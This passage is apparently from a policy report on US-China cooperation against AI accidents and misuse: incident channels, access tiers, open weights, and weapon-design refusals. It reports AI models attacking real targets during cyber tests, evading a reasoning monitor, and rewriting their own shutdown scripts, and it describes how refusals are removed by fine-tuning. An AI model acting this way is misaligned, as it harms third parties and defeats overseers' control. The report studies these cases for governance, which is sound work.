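Among companies, one disclosure can encourage another. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared nine days after OpenAI's admission and urged other laboratories to do similar reviews. This is weak evidence about governments, because customers and regulators may punish a company for keeping quiet.

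Early reports will often be incomplete. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January, which it found only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Its July report had described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were misaligned and regretted relying so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

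The Decoder reports that METR wants serious investigations, which could take weeks or months, to examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. A government deciding whether to retaliate doesn't need those answers and can't wait that long for them. It could first be told whose system is responsible for the intrusion, that nobody ordered it and what the operator is doing to stop it. That would reveal much less than an account of how the developer trained the model.

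The two governments would also have to agree on which incidents to report. The AI Kill Switch Act would require reports of events such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, but only if they happened outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack and all four of Anthropic's incidents happened during tests, so a US-China incident channel that used the same definition would exclude them.

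### Does safety work give away capabilities or secrets?

A state may want its rival to have these properties and still worry about what it would reveal by helping. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of cooperating on AI safety research. Joint work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a partner an opening to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw. They then consider how these risks apply to four areas of research:

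| Research area | Main concerns | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about an AI system or its computers | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security; a partner may plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Easier |
| Protocols: shared procedures and standards | Few, if they set down what both sides already know, though states may try to bend standards in their favour | Easier |
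| Infrastructure: shared computers and research software | A partner may reuse it to build capabilities, learn about national systems or tamper with it | Harder |
| Evaluation: testing what models can do | Ways of drawing out a model's best performance can improve a rival's model; cyber tests may expose secrets | Harder |

These judgements are relative. Testing models for false or biased answers, for instance, carries little risk even though it is a form of evaluation. Bucknall and colleagues also think that rivals could evaluate systems for monitoring and controlling AI more safely than they could evaluate the models themselves.

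Most of the work on the four accident properties needs no joint research. Each state can build its own stop orders, test environments and protections for weights. A common definition of an incident is a protocol, and protocols are one of the easier areas for cooperation. Proving to another state that these properties hold is harder. To show that its most capable model obeys shutdown orders, a state might have to let outsiders test it, and they could learn what else the model can do.

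Bengio and colleagues are more optimistic in the Singapore Consensus. The paper has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the American side and Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance on the Chinese side. It describes much safety research as an "area of mutual interest", in which developers risk little by working together, just as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. Its examples include incident reporting, risk thresholds, standards for AI agents, and hardware that can prove a state is keeping a commitment.

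The Consensus cites Bucknall and colleagues in support, but it lists risk evaluations among the promising areas, whereas they placed evaluation among the harder ones. The two views are partly compatible. Both states would benefit from better tests for dangerous capabilities, but neither would want to share its best methods for drawing them out. Contributors to the Consensus are mostly researchers, company staff and officials from safety institutes, who can't make commitments on behalf of an army or an intelligence service.

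The Consensus partly supports the worry about capabilities, warning that methods for overseeing highly capable AI can also help developers build systems that humans can no longer reliably monitor. But it finds that developers could probably have prevented some recent incidents with established methods. To that extent, rivals can reduce accidents without exchanging secrets.

### Safeguards that take time

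Safeguards can also delay a developer enough that it falls behind in a race, and a state that fears this may adopt them only if its rival does too. The length of the delay depends on the safeguard.

Isolating a test environment properly is quick compared with training a frontier model, and Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also found that its new live monitors, which block dangerous actions, reliably catch this kind of behaviour. A separate monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as a simulation.

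Removing the fault from the model itself is much slower. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still misbehaved roughly 30 per cent of the time, and Anthropic has found no single cause. A developer that held back every model until the rate was close to zero might wait months or years. Anthropic cites the difficulty of this research as one reason it supports a "coordinated, verifiable" approach to pacing frontier AI. A developer that feared losing ground by waiting alone would have good reason to want such an agreement.

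### Could safety make a rival's weapons more usable?

Bucknall and colleagues draw on *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), a study of nuclear safety assistance by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, to explain why the United States could share the basic designs of permissive action links, its locks on nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. Both countries saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Sharing the designs would have been harder if the locks had been built so deeply into the warheads that nobody could explain one without the other.

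Even a simple lock can make a weapon more usable, because a leader who worries less about a rogue officer may spread weapons among more units or move them closer to a border. The problem is probably greater with AI, because a lock doesn't make a warhead more accurate or powerful, whereas an agent that follows instructions and stays on its assigned task is a better agent. Bengio and colleagues describe doubts about reliability and security as a leading obstacle to adopting AI agents. They have the economy in mind, but armies presumably have similar doubts. If American research resolved them, China's armed forces might put agents into service sooner.

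If China would field an unreliable AI system anyway, the United States is better off helping to make it safer. But if unreliability is the only thing keeping China from fielding it, American help could leave the United States worse off. The United States can reduce this risk by sharing requirements and general principles while keeping its training methods secret. The published Singapore Consensus already contains principles of this kind, including that operators should be able to interrupt an agent and should give it only the access it needs.

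Nuclear cooperation between the United States and China concentrated on civilian work. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes exchanges on nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil safety and security. China was a latecomer eager to learn, and the United States led every field. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. According to NTI (2026), a nuclear security non-profit, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, although experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. Official engagement broke down even though both governments presumably still want nuclear material kept safe, which is a good reason to prefer safeguards that each state can maintain without the other.

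### Which properties need both sides

Reliable stop orders, isolated testing, authorisation checks and protections against unauthorised copying clearly pass the test. Each state would want them for its own systems, including military ones, whatever its rival did, and would usually be glad if the rival had them too. The same is true of requiring companies to report incidents to their own government, and of explaining an accident that the rival has already noticed.

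Delaying a powerful model for months to make it safer counts as a common-interest property only if both states do it or the state that waits has a long enough lead. Routinely reporting accidents that the rival hasn't noticed also depends on reciprocity. Both practices remain common-interest properties when they apply to companies, because neither state loses a military use it values.

A duty to report every accident involving the armed forces or intelligence services would be a mixed property. It would reduce the risk of mistaken retaliation but could also expose secret operations or the tools behind them. Governments would probably insist on an exemption, even though a rival would be especially likely to mistake a military system's accident for an attack.

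## Keeping powerful models from criminals and terrorists

Measures against misuse by non-state actors can exempt the state, because they control who may use a model and what it will do for them. An identity check would still keep a terrorist from opening an account even if every army and intelligence service were exempt. Rules against accidents, by contrast, have to cover every system a state runs, including its military ones.

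Experts in both countries see room for such measures. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, list AI that helps terrorist organisations among the risks no country can handle alone. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the July conference in Shanghai, rates proposals against bad actors in the cyber, biological and chemical fields as more viable than proposals about loss of control. Trump was less sure in a May interview with Fox News, reproduced by Geopolitechs, in which he said it was "a little hard" to put on guardrails while competing. His objection has little force against a measure that holds neither state back, but some measures against criminals would do so.

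### Checking who the customer is

A company that sells access to a model over the internet can decide how much help each customer gets. In cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask for much the same things, OpenAI does this through a programme called Daybreak:

| Level | Who can have it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Secure programming, code review and patching, with the usual refusals |
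| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response and similar work, with fewer refusals on some models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Authorised attack tests and vulnerability research, with fewer refusals on stronger models and access to specialised cyber models |

An individual applicant needs a paid account, a physical security key and an identity check. The check includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The key makes it harder for a criminal who can't pass the check to take over the account of someone who has. A patient criminal might still set up a plausible security firm, so these checks make misuse harder but can't rule it out.

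Anthropic also limits what customers receive. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that letting users prompt the model directly is the riskiest arrangement. The company is therefore working with partners to build Mythos 5 into security products that return only a defined result, such as a patch for a flaw, so that users cannot ask for an attack on the same flaw.

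Arrangements like these could have prevented the refusals that Hugging Face's defenders met in July, but only if the company had already obtained approval. OpenAI has a separate application route for governments, so military network defenders can apply for the same help as a bank's defenders. But OpenAI restricts Daybreak to defensive work on systems that the customer owns or has permission to test, which rules out breaking into a foreign network. This limit on purpose, unlike the identity check, restricts a cyber command unless its government negotiates other terms or runs its own model.

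A government can also use access tiers against its rival. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department placed controls on Anthropic's latest products in early June 2026 because of their hacking capabilities, and has since removed them. Later that month, the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American cybersecurity firms (Fatimah, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, 2026). Restricting access by nationality may keep a model from foreign criminals, but it also keeps a Chinese hospital from using that model to find flaws in its own systems before attackers do. Beijing would have little reason to accept such a restriction as part of a common standard.

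### Chan's three proposals

In January 2026 the Brookings Institution published *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue it has run with Tsinghua University since 2019. In the opening essay, Kyle Chan writes that for several hundred dollars, anyone can use a model that outperforms all but the best human programmers. Small groups may therefore be able to do harm that once required a sophisticated military. He is particularly concerned about biological weapons, because a model could guide a novice through obtaining materials, making a pathogen and spreading it.

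Chan wants the two countries to agree on guidelines for what their models should refuse to do in the cyber, chemical and biological fields. Otherwise he expects "safety arbitrage", in which malicious users seek out the least restrictive models in either country. An American model's refusal would do little good if an equally capable Chinese model helped the same terrorist.

Suppose, for illustration, that common guardrails prevent attacks that would do 4 units of damage to each country, cost each country's industry 1 unit, and work only if both countries adopt them, because attackers otherwise switch models. If both adopt, each gains 3. A country that adopts alone loses 1, and one that holds out gets 0 whatever the other does. If *p* is the probability that the rival adopts, adopting yields 3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1 on average, so it is worthwhile when *p* is above 1/4. The literal answer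 to the unilateral question is no, although neither country has given up a military use. But this is a much easier problem than accident prevention during a race, where a state needed to be at least two-thirds confident that its rival would be careful. Here, a state gains nothing by holding out while its rival is careful.

Zheng Lefeng, replying to Chan, argues that action by two countries is not enough, because attackers can exploit the least regulated system anywhere. In the example, a capable model from a third country would leave the United States and China with the cost of 1 and no benefit. The danger is limited for now because, as Chan notes, American and Chinese laboratories develop the vast majority of the best models.

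Zheng compares the problem with keeping nuclear weapons from terrorists. That effort relied on controlling scarce materials, on making each government responsible for the companies and people under its jurisdiction, and on major powers agreeing that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium to guard, but governments can still police their own companies and agree on unacceptable uses. Zheng wants Washington and Beijing to settle a few red lines between themselves and then take them to the United Nations. Zheng also thinks this subject has an advantage over military or economic ones, because the aim is to restrict third parties' access to dangerous capabilities rather than constrain either country's AI development.

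Second, Chan proposes that the two countries share information about people who try to misuse models. They could exchange examples of prompts and answers, patterns of behaviour, and the names of suspected individuals or groups. This could reveal a campaign that uses an American model for one step and a Chinese model for the next, which either country might miss on its own. Their limited cooperation on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs provides some precedent.

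Some of this information would be dangerous to share. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, supports exchanges on how to test models for extreme risks, but he would have both sides withhold specialised knowledge in fields such as biology and the ways they prompt models to disclose sensitive data. Reports of misuse should be treated with the same caution, since a prompt that got a model to help with a pathogen could be used again. A description of the method and the suspect, without the prompt, would often be enough.

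Finally, Chan proposes emergency contacts for cases such as a private group attacking one country and making it look as if the other did it. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September could serve this purpose. A government that reports an attack by criminals also reveals less about itself than one that reports an accident with its own model.

### What would make cooperation work

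Michael O'Hanlon supports Chan's proposals but doubts they will be enough. Biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive physical footprints that make nuclear facilities easier to monitor, and states have never devised a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. He sees promise in screening people who want to use advanced tools for making DNA and in what he calls "societal verification" of the work of top scientists. But he thinks these efforts will probably succeed only if the major powers act with shared purpose instead of using advanced technologies against one another. He ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a political arrangement that both can accept.

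If O'Hanlon is right, rivals can't separate their common interests from the rest of their relationship for long. This seems too pessimistic about model refusals and identity checks, which keep working during a quarrel because each country runs them at home. He has a stronger case on shared lists of suspects, which a hostile government can withhold or falsify.

Qi Haotian is more hopeful, on three conditions. Cooperation should address specific dangers, such as intrusions into hospitals or help with designing pathogens, so that the two governments needn't agree on political values. It should proceed in small, separate steps, starting with each country adopting similar guardrails on how AI models answer chemical and biological questions. It should also leave room for economic development, particularly in poorer countries, by targeting clearly defined misuse instead of limiting the spread of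 AI in general.

The second condition matches Jervis's advice to break a large exchange into small ones. The third is harder to meet, because the most effective way to keep a dangerous model from terrorists may be to keep it from many other people too.

### When a private hacker works for a state

Qi also questions the distinction between states and non-state actors that all of Chan's proposals rely on. AI models, cloud services and skilled people cross borders, and companies and individual developers often stand between government regulation and private use. Qi concludes that commitments between governments aren't enough, and wants industry and research institutions involved, much as laboratories and health authorities work together to detect epidemics.

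Proxies, private groups that act for a state while the state denies it, make the divide even less clear. In July 2020 the US Justice Department announced charges against two Chinese hackers, Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi, over a hacking campaign of more than ten years. According to the indictment, they stole some information for their own profit and some for China's Ministry of State Security, and tried to extort cryptocurrency from at least one victim. In March 2025 the department charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company that allegedly billed two Chinese ministries about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it hacked. Prosecutors said i-Soon sometimes broke into systems on its own initiative and then looked for a government buyer. These are a rival government's allegations, and China denies sponsoring such attacks.

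If the two countries agree to keep private hackers away from their most capable models, a ministry that has hired a company like i-Soon can still vouch for the company's staff or give them a private copy of a model. Vouching creates a record that makes the work harder to deny, but the ministry keeps its contractor. It can't so easily vouch for a hacker who hasn't yet offered it anything. If the rule were honestly enforced, the ministry would therefore lose some of the stolen information that freelancers now bring it.

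American agencies hire contractors too, but an agency that uses formal contracts can identify its contractors in advance. The rule would most constrain a state that relies on hackers it doesn't want to acknowledge. It looks like a common-interest property, but it would partly limit that state's own advantage.

Proxies cause even more trouble for information sharing. If an American company traced a hacking campaign to a set of accounts and Washington passed the details to Beijing, those details might reach the ministry that ordered the campaign. The ministry would learn which operations the Americans had discovered and could move its hackers to new accounts. Each government would probably start by sharing information about groups that threaten both countries, and withhold it about anyone who might work for the other. An emergency contact has a related weakness, since a government that used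 a proxy would also blame the attack on criminals.

The problem is much smaller for biological attacks. A government can use a hired hacker for years with limited risk to itself, but an epidemic started by a proxy could spread back to its own population.

### Models that anyone can download

A provider's identity checks and filters don't cover downloaded copies of a model. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test that roughly indicates how much the filters can help. The safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12 per cent of the time with them. The test wasn't about crime, but a criminal who downloads a model also runs it without those guardrails.

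*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by the British government's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes can be enough to remove the refusals trained into a model. So a serious rule about who may use a dangerous model must also cover publishing its weights.

A ban on publishing powerful model weights would hurt China more than the United States. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, explain that China supports open weights partly to offset a shortage of computing power, which leading Chinese AI founders estimate leaves it about two years behind. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a US congressional commission, links the open models to China's industrial strength. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to closed models, so a ban would remove some of the cheaper competition from DeepSeek,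 Z.ai and Moonshot that Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes.

This burden is commercial. The ban wouldn't stop China's army from using the models, because a Chinese developer could still give it the weights privately. But a government that cares about relative gains may refuse a deal that makes both countries safer if it also makes its rival's companies richer.

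American and European companies release open weights too. Many Chinese laboratories initially built on Meta's models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, and OpenAI and the French company Mistral have also published weights. A ban on all downloadable models would therefore hurt developers and users in the United States and France as well as China. But a rule aimed at catastrophic misuse would probably cover only the most capable models, and Chinese companies lead among those that anyone can download. When Moonshot announced in July that it would release Kimi K3's weights, one independent index ranked the model third among all models, open or closed, according to Lawfare.

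China may restrict some of its models anyway. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed new limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Cheung and Wang see Beijing moving towards a tiered system that would release basic models freely, subject frontier models to security review and keep the most sensitive ones in China. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* cautions that the government had decided nothing and that the proposal came from an unofficial meeting of legal scholars. In October the government did propose new export controls. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets them as a sign that Beijing can shut off the supply of open models, although it isn't doing so now.

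A Chinese export control is only partly a safeguard against crime. It would make it harder for criminals abroad to get a model, which helps the United States, but criminals in China might still be able to use it. The control could also deny American companies a useful tool. DeepSeek's policy of December 3 is closer to what Chan has in mind, because it requires separate approval for offering a model online and for releasing its weights. DeepSeek will compare each model it considers releasing with the strongest model that people can already download, and with leading closed models. If DeepSeek bases its decision on that comparison, every powerful release by an American or European company will make the next Chinese one easier to justify.

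### Could restrictions make things worse?

Gomes argues that restricting open weights without offering a supervised alternative can reduce safety. People who still want the models may turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or unmonitored copies. Countries that can't train their own models become more dependent on a few foreign companies. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the graphics processors AI requires.

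Gomes supports the argument with examples of people evading other restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled AI chips. In a 2025 survey, 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that their employees were using banned AI tools. These examples show that people may still want something after it is banned, but not how many terrorists a ban would stop. Some attackers lack the money or skill to get round one. Hugging Face's need to fall back on an open Chinese model is better evidence that restrictions can do harm.

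Closed models aren't fully secure either. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own customisation service to weaken the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. But OpenAI can monitor that service and close an account, whereas a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Gomes would put safeguards into AI chips, so that anyone could have the weights but the hardware would record or limit dangerous uses. This would spread the burden more evenly, but older chips would remain in use for years. Until those are replaced, delaying the release of weights may be the best compromise. Anthropic gave a small group of defenders early access to its Mythos models so that they could repair flaws before similar models became widely available. A developer of open weights could also give defenders early access before publishing,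 and lose some months of business instead of all of it.

### Which measures both states would still want

| Measure | When a state uses proxies | When anyone can download a capable model | Common-interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing chemical and biological help to the public | Little changes | Users can remove the refusal | Yes |
| Identity checks for powerful cyber tools | The state must vouch for its hackers or supply them itself | Criminals can avoid the check | Yes, for a state that can acknowledge its contractors |
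| Sharing information on malicious users | Reports may warn the people behind an attack | Providers see less of the misuse | Yes, for groups that threaten both states |
| Emergency contacts | A state may blame criminals falsely | Investigators may find it harder to trace the user | Yes |
| Limits on publishing the most capable weights | Little changes if proxies can get a private copy | The limit must cover other countries' developers too | Yes, but China bears more of the commercial cost |

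Guardrails against chemical and biological misuse are the best place to start, because neither government values a proxy relationship that depends on the public having help with chemical or biological weapons. The two governments could adopt them for hosted models without first settling the dispute over open weights. But the guardrails would protect either country only to the extent that terrorists couldn't download an equally capable model, so even this measure depends on what Chinese, American and European developers publish.

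## Refusing to help design weapons

A rule that AI models must not help design weapons would cover nerve agents, nuclear warheads and artillery shells alike, but governments treat these very differently. The United States and China have both renounced biological and chemical weapons. Both keep nuclear weapons while trying to stop others from getting them, and both buy new conventional weapons every year. Their armed forces would therefore lose nothing under the rule for some types of weapon and a great deal for others, so each type has to be considered separately.

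### Biological and chemical weapons

Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention commits member states never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons in much the same way, and also bans their use. The United States and China belong to both treaties, so a model that refuses to help design these weapons deprives neither country of a lawful weapon. A government that asked for a military exemption would suggest by asking that it wanted the weapons.

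According to an American statement of March 2025, reproduced in Scoop's *Commemorating The 50th Anniversary Of The Biological Weapons Convention*, the United States unilaterally renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty was negotiated. These weapons are also a poor military tool. Lewis (2026) argues in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that they are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. He thinks AI makes more sophisticated designs easier but does not solve these problems. He overstates the case when he says they have been used in only two small attacks, since Japan spread disease in China during the Second World War. But few modern armies seem to want them.

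Chemical weapons are a less clear case. Erath (2026), in *Time To Fund the OPCW*, notes a general view that they have little military use, yet they have killed thousands since 1993. Intelligence services may value them more than armies do. In July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). It accused them of helping to develop the nerve agent used against a former Russian spy in England in 2018 and a chemical believed to have killed the opposition activist Alexei Navalny in 2024.

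A refusal would deny a service help designing such poisons, but its government could hardly object in a negotiation without admitting that it was breaking the treaty.

### Defensive research and suspected weapons programmes

Both treaties allow defensive work. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains the biological convention's general purpose criterion, which prohibits any relevant material or technology unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The same work on a pathogen can therefore be lawful vaccine research or an unlawful weapons project. The chemical convention permits protective research, riot control by police, and military chemistry that doesn't rely on poisoning people, such as work on explosives and rocket fuel.

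A model that refused every question about dangerous pathogens would hinder army doctors, and one that refused all military chemistry would interfere with work on ordinary ammunition. To refuse more narrowly, a model has to judge what the user intends, which is difficult. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* says that the use of a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's purpose. It describes how Anthropic, in a September 2026 threat report, combined technical signs with context such as the user's institution and attempts to hide their identity. In one case Claude still supplied information that could have contributed to a weapon, because the research also had peaceful uses.

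Developers could give approved laboratories, including military ones, a model with fewer restrictions. Defensive research could then continue, but a rival would wonder what else those laboratories were doing with the model.

That suspicion already exists. The State Department's compliance report of April 2025 alleges that China's military continued biological and toxin research with potential military applications in 2024 and used AI in the work, according to The Washington Times (2025). The report also raises concerns about Russia, North Korea and Iran. The allegations about China come from a rival government, and much medical research also has "potential military applications". China loses nothing by requiring refusals in commercial models if the allegations are false. Even if they are true, the refusals would barely slow the programme, because an army can train its own model or remove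 the refusals from an open one.

The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) records a common complaint that arms control does little to restrain America's adversaries and restrains its own forces too much. Refusals to help design biological weapons can also be criticized for doing little to restrain adversaries, but hardly for restraining American forces too much, as long as defensive laboratories keep their access.

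NTI argues that Beijing could see exclusion from powerful American AI as a threat and reconsider whether Washington wants biological weapons. NTI draws on Jervis's work on how leaders assume the worst of a rival and carry suspicion from one subject to another. It offers no evidence that Chinese leaders have reached this conclusion, but American reassurances alone probably wouldn't stop them from reaching it.

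Inspections can ease such fears, but only the chemical convention provides for them. China declared a small former offensive programme in 1997 and has since dismantled it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had carried out more than 500 inspections there by 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. The United States alleged in 2003 that China had an advanced chemical weapons research programme, but it has since softened its allegations, perhaps partly because of the inspections.

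The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification mechanism half a century after it took effect, according to *Statement on Biological Weapons*, which Lentzos (2025) wrote for a UN committee. The United States rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001. Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that some experts increasingly doubt that true verification is possible, because the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon.

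Refusals are easier to check in public models, because American and Chinese officials with accounts can put test questions to each other's models. Neither side can test a model that the other's army runs in private.

### Trump's proposal for AI verification

On September 23, 2025, Trump promised the UN General Assembly that the United States would work with other countries to make states obey the Biological Weapons Convention. The means would be a new "AI verification system" that he said all of them could trust. Fluegel saw this as a meaningful change, because the United States had long resisted verification proposals. Russia called the idea "brilliant".

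Little followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) found that less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech covered the subject, and found no document explaining the plan. The United States submitted no working paper to the convention's meetings that December. It instead held a lunchtime event in Geneva, where the flyer for *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025) listed "What exactly is AI?" among the topics for discussion.

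The main speaker, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno, suggested that AI could help governments complete their voluntary declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He also said that AI might eventually support verification, but his closing remarks on verification did not mention AI. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) described his attendance as a sign of high-level political attention, which may be right, but that attention produced no visible plan.

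The convention's members kept negotiating a broader package of reforms in 2026. In February the United States wanted future verification talks to focus on Articles I and II, but many other delegations wanted a wider scope. Those articles contain the ban and the duty to destroy or convert existing stocks. In August the Americans raised questions about the words "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The daily accounts of these two sessions record no further discussion of Trump's AI system.

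By the end of August, negotiators had at least informally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft text. Even if they agree on the rest, the draft would only lead to another working group on compliance and verification, which the 2027 review conference would have to establish. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), five negotiating days were left. The last session opens on December 7, and any country can block the result.

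Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI can't create a verification regime that the convention's members haven't agreed to, though it could help them compare and interpret information.

Suppose an AI system examines records from 10,000 laboratories, five of which hide weapons work. If it catches all five and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, it flags about 105 laboratories, about 100 of them innocent. Someone would then have to visit them, but the convention gives no inspector the right to do so. Acting on the flags alone could be disastrous. Lewis recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons production.

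### Nuclear weapons

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Article I forbids them to help any non-nuclear state make nuclear weapons. The United States and China therefore share an interest in AI models that refuse design help to other states and to terrorists. Another nuclear-armed state could threaten either country, so each would want its own models to refuse regardless of what the other country did.

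The exemption has to be narrower here than in the general test. If every state's armed forces were exempt, a government seeking its first nuclear weapon could ask an American or Chinese model for help. Limiting the exemption to the five recognised nuclear-weapon states' own programmes would avoid this. Each model's help would also have to stay within its own country, because a company that published a capable model's weights would give everyone the same help.

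The recognised states have accepted much weaker duties for their own arsenals. *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference* (Yeaw, 2026) described an obligation on all parties to pursue negotiations related to nuclear disarmament and arms control. The treaty sets no date for disarmament and doesn't stop the five from maintaining or renewing their weapons. China and France are expanding their stockpiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference* (2026). *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026) reported that the 2026 review conference ended without an agreed outcome.

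American weapons laboratories already use general-purpose AI. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers there and at the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, Livermore and Sandia. The announcement doesn't show that anyone uses the model to design warheads, but a model that refused everything connected with nuclear weapons would be of little use to the people who maintain them. There is much less public evidence about AI at China's weapons laboratories, though China is enlarging its arsenal and has the same reasons to want the help.

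The American government also helps AI developers refuse weapons requests. In 2025 Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, on a filter that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. The agency can consistently want that filter on public models and a more helpful model in its own laboratories.

Cooperation on the details would be harder, because a list of the questions a model must refuse could reveal which knowledge matters. Each government can do some of the work alone. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the American security think tank CNAS, proposes that the Department of Energy set up a classified programme to test Chinese AI systems. The US could then learn whether a published Chinese model gave dangerous answers without showing China the questions, although it would have to reveal something if it wanted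 the developer to fix the model.

### Conventional weapons, drones and targeting software

No treaty bans conventional weapons in general, but a few ban particular types. The United States and China have both accepted a ban on lasers designed to blind people, so an AI's refusal to help design them would not deprive either state of a lawful weapon. For nearly everything else, including missiles, drones and the software that finds targets for them, a refusal limits the military advantage of the state using the AI.

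Both countries' forces want this help. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security. CNAS cites a 2025 study of DeepSeek's use in China's military and public security systems, and concludes that Chinese AI systems enhance the country's military capabilities. CNAS argues for a tougher American policy, and its summary doesn't show how much the models help in the field. But neither government acts as if it would give up these models while its rival kept them.

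A rule that exempted every state's forces would still cover private users. Chan lists cheap drones that can find and strike targets on their own among the weapons that AI might help private groups deploy. Both governments would presumably want models to refuse such groups. But much of the work on a military drone is ordinary engineering, such as improving its battery or getting its camera to recognise a vehicle. A broad refusal would hinder makers of farm drones, while a terrorist could get round a narrow one by asking for help with each part separately. Checking customers would probably help more than banning the subject.

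A rule that bound the armed forces would also be hard to apply evenly. An army could take an open model, remove its refusals and run it in private, so the rule would mostly restrain whichever side relied on commercial services and kept its word. Limiting the rule to models above some level of capability would create another dispute, because it would affect the country with the strongest models first. Lewis says that in past talks on conventional arms, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but left out its own. American negotiators would probably examine any capability threshold for the same tactic.

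The table applies both questions to a refusal to help design each type of weapon. Whether a weapon may choose its own targets is a separate matter.

| Weapon type | Existing legal duty | Would the refusal still achieve its purpose if all armed forces and intelligence services were exempt? | Would a state hold its own forces to it if the rival did not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Complete ban, without formal verification | Yes against terrorists; the treaty permits defensive work but no weapons | Yes, as the United States did in 1969 |
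| Chemical | Complete ban, with inspections | Yes against terrorists; the treaty permits protective work and some other uses | Yes, unless it secretly values such weapons |
| Nuclear, for other states and private groups | Recognised nuclear states may not help non-nuclear states | Only if the exemption is limited to the recognised states' own programmes | Yes |
| Nuclear, for a recognised state's own arsenal | Duty to negotiate on disarmament, but no ban on keeping weapons | No | No |
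| Conventional weapons, drones and targeting software | No general ban, but bans on a few types | Only against private users | No, apart from types it has already renounced |

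## Refusing offensive cyber work

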